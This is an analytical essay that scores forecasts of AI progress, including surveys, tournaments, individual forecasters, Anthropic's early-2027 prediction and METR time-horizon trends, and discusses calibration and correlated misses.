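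He scored his own forecasts by checking whether each outcome fell inside his interval. Three of the five did, and the other two were far above their intervals. Whether this is a good result depends on what probability he meant the intervals to cover. If they run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as LEAP's usually do, a calibrated forecaster would get about three out of five. If they were 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of the five only about 8% of the time.

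Todd's exercise was more likely to find underestimates than overestimates, because he published it in October 2026 and most of the questions run until December. A forecast that was too low can be proved wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. Two of his three successes, on time horizon and revenue, are also provisional, and he thinks his revenue forecast may turn out to be too high.

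The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians may need years to validate the result. In late November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. If the results hold up, his Brier loss on that question is 0.86.

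Todd has an interest in the outcome. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that almost everyone underestimated AI supports him. He also chose the questions and judged the answers. But he published his own worst misses, with useful explanations. He had often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He had also assumed that a benchmark score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady growth on a logarithmic scale would take it from 10% to 20%.

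### A survey that asked for intervals

The best direct evidence on calibration comes from the AI Digest survey, whose median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the outcomes. Roughly a third of its 421 respondents also gave 80% intervals, and Epoch AI reports how many of those intervals contained the true value.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
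|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the score, almost exactly the expected share. The share falls to about 65% for revenue and public concern. However, the 906 intervals cover only seven outcomes. If FrontierMath had stalled at 25%, more than a hundred people could have all missed at once, and the same group would have looked overconfident. The OSWorld figure may also predate Epoch AI's correction of that score.

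Respondents overestimated some outcomes and underestimated others. The median respondent expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best system scored 80.9%. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share. They expected combined revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was probably about $6.4 billion.

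Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had an average Brier loss of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to conclude much.

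Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she describes her forecasts as somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which she had forecast at $17 billion. She also listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by December 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the first five and one of the harder five.

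In August she checked them, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In the easier group, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, and it could probably write a simple visual novel. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and thought it had not quite managed a coherent four-minute video. In the harder group, AI had come closest to writing a publishable mathematics paper, because it had proved new results but perhaps couldn't explain them well enough. It had not organised a wedding, matched top players at a new card game, or made a festival-quality film or a very good text game.

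She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her probabilities could still turn out well calibrated, because they concern only whether AI does each task by December. Her forecast of the 50% time horizon did worse. By early March, she already thought her median of 24 hours for the end of the year was clearly too low.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

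In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Ryan Greenblatt tried to make the prediction testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, late 2025). He took it to require AI that could almost fully automate AI research, most remote scientific research and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as wrong.

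He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%. Anthropic had not stated a probability, and its wording ranged from "we expect" to "could emerge", so he assumed 50%. If powerful AI does not arrive by then, the evidence will favour his forecast by less than 2 to 1 (94% against 50%). If it does, the evidence will favour Anthropic's by more than 8 to 1 (50% against 6%).

To get milestones that could be checked before 2027, Greenblatt compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. On this schedule, AI would usually succeed at tasks that take an engineer a day by March 2026 and at tasks that take two weeks by June, and it would fully automate research engineering by December. He expected AI to usually succeed at day-long tasks only around the end of 2026. Extrapolating METR's trend gave a 50% horizon of about 16 hours by then, and he guessed that the horizon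 on real tasks inside an AI company would be half as long.

METR's measured time horizon reached 16 hours by May, about seven months earlier than he expected and only slightly behind the fast schedule. Nobody knows whether AI then met the June milestone. Greenblatt's conversion equates two weeks of work with a METR horizon of about 160 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks could measure. His conversion may also be too generous, since Naam's analysis of OpenAI's internal figures shows much slower growth on real research work.

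METR's report on Anthropic was a second surprise, since it implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times, while Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had expected 1.15 to 1.3. But Greenblatt's essay did allow for a speed-up of roughly this size. He wrote that AI could make engineers ten times as productive and still speed up overall progress by only about 70%, and he put the chance of at least a tenfold gain in engineering by the end of 2026 at 15%.

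METR's estimate also depends on which AI models it includes. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration falls from a factor of about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.3, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range.

Anthropic's prediction was still unresolved in late November 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Cotra thinks it already has. But a company can double its pace long before its AI can replace its researchers, so this makes the prediction more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

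Another prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already missed its date. In March 2025 he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't happened, though he also considered the share of code written by AI a poor measure of its usefulness. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website by AI Forecast Ledger, counts the forecast as a miss, along with Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The website tracks the "loudest" predictions, so it probably selects unusually bold ones. These misses are compatible with Todd's rule of thumb, because a forecast that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

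### Testing a simple trend

The calculation needs only a starting value and a growth rate. METR's January 2026 figures put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes. Suppose a forecaster doubles this every 207 days, slightly less than seven months. The 273 days to 24 November 2025 contain 1.32 doublings, so the forecast for that date is

60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes.

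Claude Opus 4.5 came out that day. METR measured its time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1. The measured rise from 60 to 320 minutes corresponds to a doubling every 113 days.

The result depends heavily on which model the calculation starts from, and on METR's choice of tasks.

| Starting model | METR's task set | Starting horizon | Forecast for 24 November 2025 | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
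|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | New | 3.5 minutes | 95 minutes | 320 (170 to 729) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | New | 3.6 minutes | 44 minutes | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | New | 60 minutes | 150 minutes | 320 (170 to 729) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | New | 214 minutes | 308 minutes | 320 (170 to 729) |
| o1, December 2024 | Old | 39 minutes | 128 minutes | 289 (109 to 1,225) |

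The trend looks excellent when the forecast starts from GPT-5. When it starts from o1 on the old tasks, the forecast is still less than half the measured value, but it falls inside METR's much wider interval. An analyst who chose the starting model after seeing the results could therefore make the same growth rate pass or fail. The 60-minute figure comes from the new task set, which METR had not published when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so nobody could have made exactly this forecast at the time.

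METR's interval covers uncertainty about Opus 4.5's horizon but not about the starting model's, so a forecast just outside the interval is weaker evidence against the trend than it appears. The later measurements are stronger evidence against the trend. For 8 May 2026, it gives a horizon of 4.3 hours if it starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.9 hours if it starts from GPT-5, while METR's estimate was at least 16 hours.

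A doubling time of four months would have given about 280 minutes for Opus 4.5, close to the measured value. Which past years a forecaster extrapolated from therefore mattered more than whether they used a trend.

### The methods side by side

The table includes at least one AI forecast from each method. For surveys, tournaments and individual forecasters, it covers the questions with the clearest outcomes. The last column shows what can be scored.

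| Method | Question | Forecast date | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Scorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured judgement (Amodei) | AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | 3 to 6 months | Expected, with no probability | Not on time | Hit or miss only |
| Survey of AI researchers | AI solves a major open mathematics problem | December 2024 | About 29 years | 2054 | Claimed in 2026 | Median |
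| Survey with intervals (AI Digest) | Five benchmark scores | Around the end of 2024 | 1 year | 80% intervals | About 81% contained the score | Intervals |
| Tournament | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2022 | 3 years | Superforecasters 2.3%, domain experts 8.6% | Happened | Probability |
| Individual panelist (Todd) | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | From August 2025 | Up to 16 months | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Median and interval |
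| Explicit model (Cotra) | Yearly growth in effective computing | 2020 | 5 years | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | Central value |
| Revised explicit model (AI Futures Project) | AI speeds up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 | August 2026 | 3 months | Under 4% | About 1.7, from METR's rough estimate | Probability, but the outcome is uncertain |
| Strict Bayesian updating (Davidson's yearly rule) | AGI by the end of 2026 | End of 2020 | 6 years | 1.6% | Not by late November 2026 | Probability |
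| Simple trend | METR's 50% horizon | February 2025, calculated later | 9 months | 150 minutes | 320 minutes | Single value |

Strict Bayesian updating has the best score in the table, but that score is weak evidence of good calibration. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2026, the 1.6% forecast will have a Brier loss of 0.0003, but a forecast of 0% would do even better. The Bayesian fits to METR's data make more informative predictions, but they are too recent to have much of a record.

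The revised explicit model did badly on its one probability in the table, if METR's estimate is roughly right. Unstructured judgement is the hardest to score, because the people who use it seldom give probabilities. AI Digest's respondents don't really represent that method, since they answered precise questions and saw recent scores first. Their intervals are the only large set of probability forecasts here that came close to the intended coverage, and they extended only one year ahead.

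### How many separate misses were there?

Nearly all the forecasts that missed on capabilities were too low, which looks like overwhelming evidence against the people and methods behind them. How strong it is depends on whether the outcomes were independent. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the four AI outcomes that occurred, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening was

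0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. Anyone who took that figure literally would conclude that the superforecasters' view of AI was almost certainly wrong.

But the outcomes shared causes. A few companies' language models set the benchmark records, and systems built on the same technology reached the olympiad's gold standard. In the extreme case, a single quantity, such as the overall pace of progress, determines all four outcomes, and any pace fast enough for olympiad gold is also fast enough for the other three. The chance of all four is then the chance of the least likely one, 2.3%. That would still be a bad miss, but the chance is about 740 times as high as it would be if the outcomes were independent.

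The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose superforecasters had thought there was a 10% chance of rapid improvement in language models, and that in that case the four outcomes would have chances of 60%, 50%, 80% and 20%. If the outcomes were suitably unlikely without rapid improvement, their overall probabilities would be exactly the ones the superforecasters gave. The chance of all four happening together would then be about 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

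The strength of the evidence favouring the domain experts also depends on whether the outcomes were independent. The experts had given each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the outcomes were independent, together they were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. In the extreme case where all the outcomes shared one cause, the ratio is less than 4 to 1. The experts did better either way, but the lower ratio is much weaker evidence that they would do better on the next surprise.

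The more recent misses overlap in the same way, because Todd's FrontierMath forecast, LEAP's forecasts and the seven-month trend all depended on whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. A forecaster who assumed it would continue would have done well on every question, while assuming a return to the old rate would have led to forecasts that were all too low. More benchmarks from the same two years would add misses but little evidence about who forecasts well. Better evidence would require questions whose outcomes have different causes, or forecasts that cover both slowdowns and speedups in progress.

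### Calibrated, or on the favoured side?

If progress is faster than most people expect, whoever forecast the fastest progress will score best, even if their reasoning was poor. Suppose one group always forecasts twice the growth that the evidence supports, and another always forecasts half. Neither is calibrated, but the first will look skilled in a fast year and the second in a slow one.

The AI Digest survey recorded when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which allows a partial test of whether believing in fast progress was itself an advantage in forecasting 2025. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 on the benchmarks, against +0.059 for those with later dates, where higher is better. The difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.39). Nearly all the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so we can't tell from this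 survey how real sceptics would have done.

Forecasters who expect fast progress have also overestimated it on some questions, as the 2022 tournament's domain experts did on climate technology. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, posted by an author at Open Philanthropy and not thoroughly reviewed, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research output. If its result is right, those forecasters did not consistently underestimate progress, and raising all their forecasts would have made some less accurate.

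The AI Futures Project's members have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Measured progress in 2025 was slower than in *AI 2027*, though the scenario's dates were earlier than their own medians. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. METR's estimate two months later was far above what the group had expected in August. If that estimate is roughly right, even some of the people best known for expecting fast progress put too little probability on it coming sooner.
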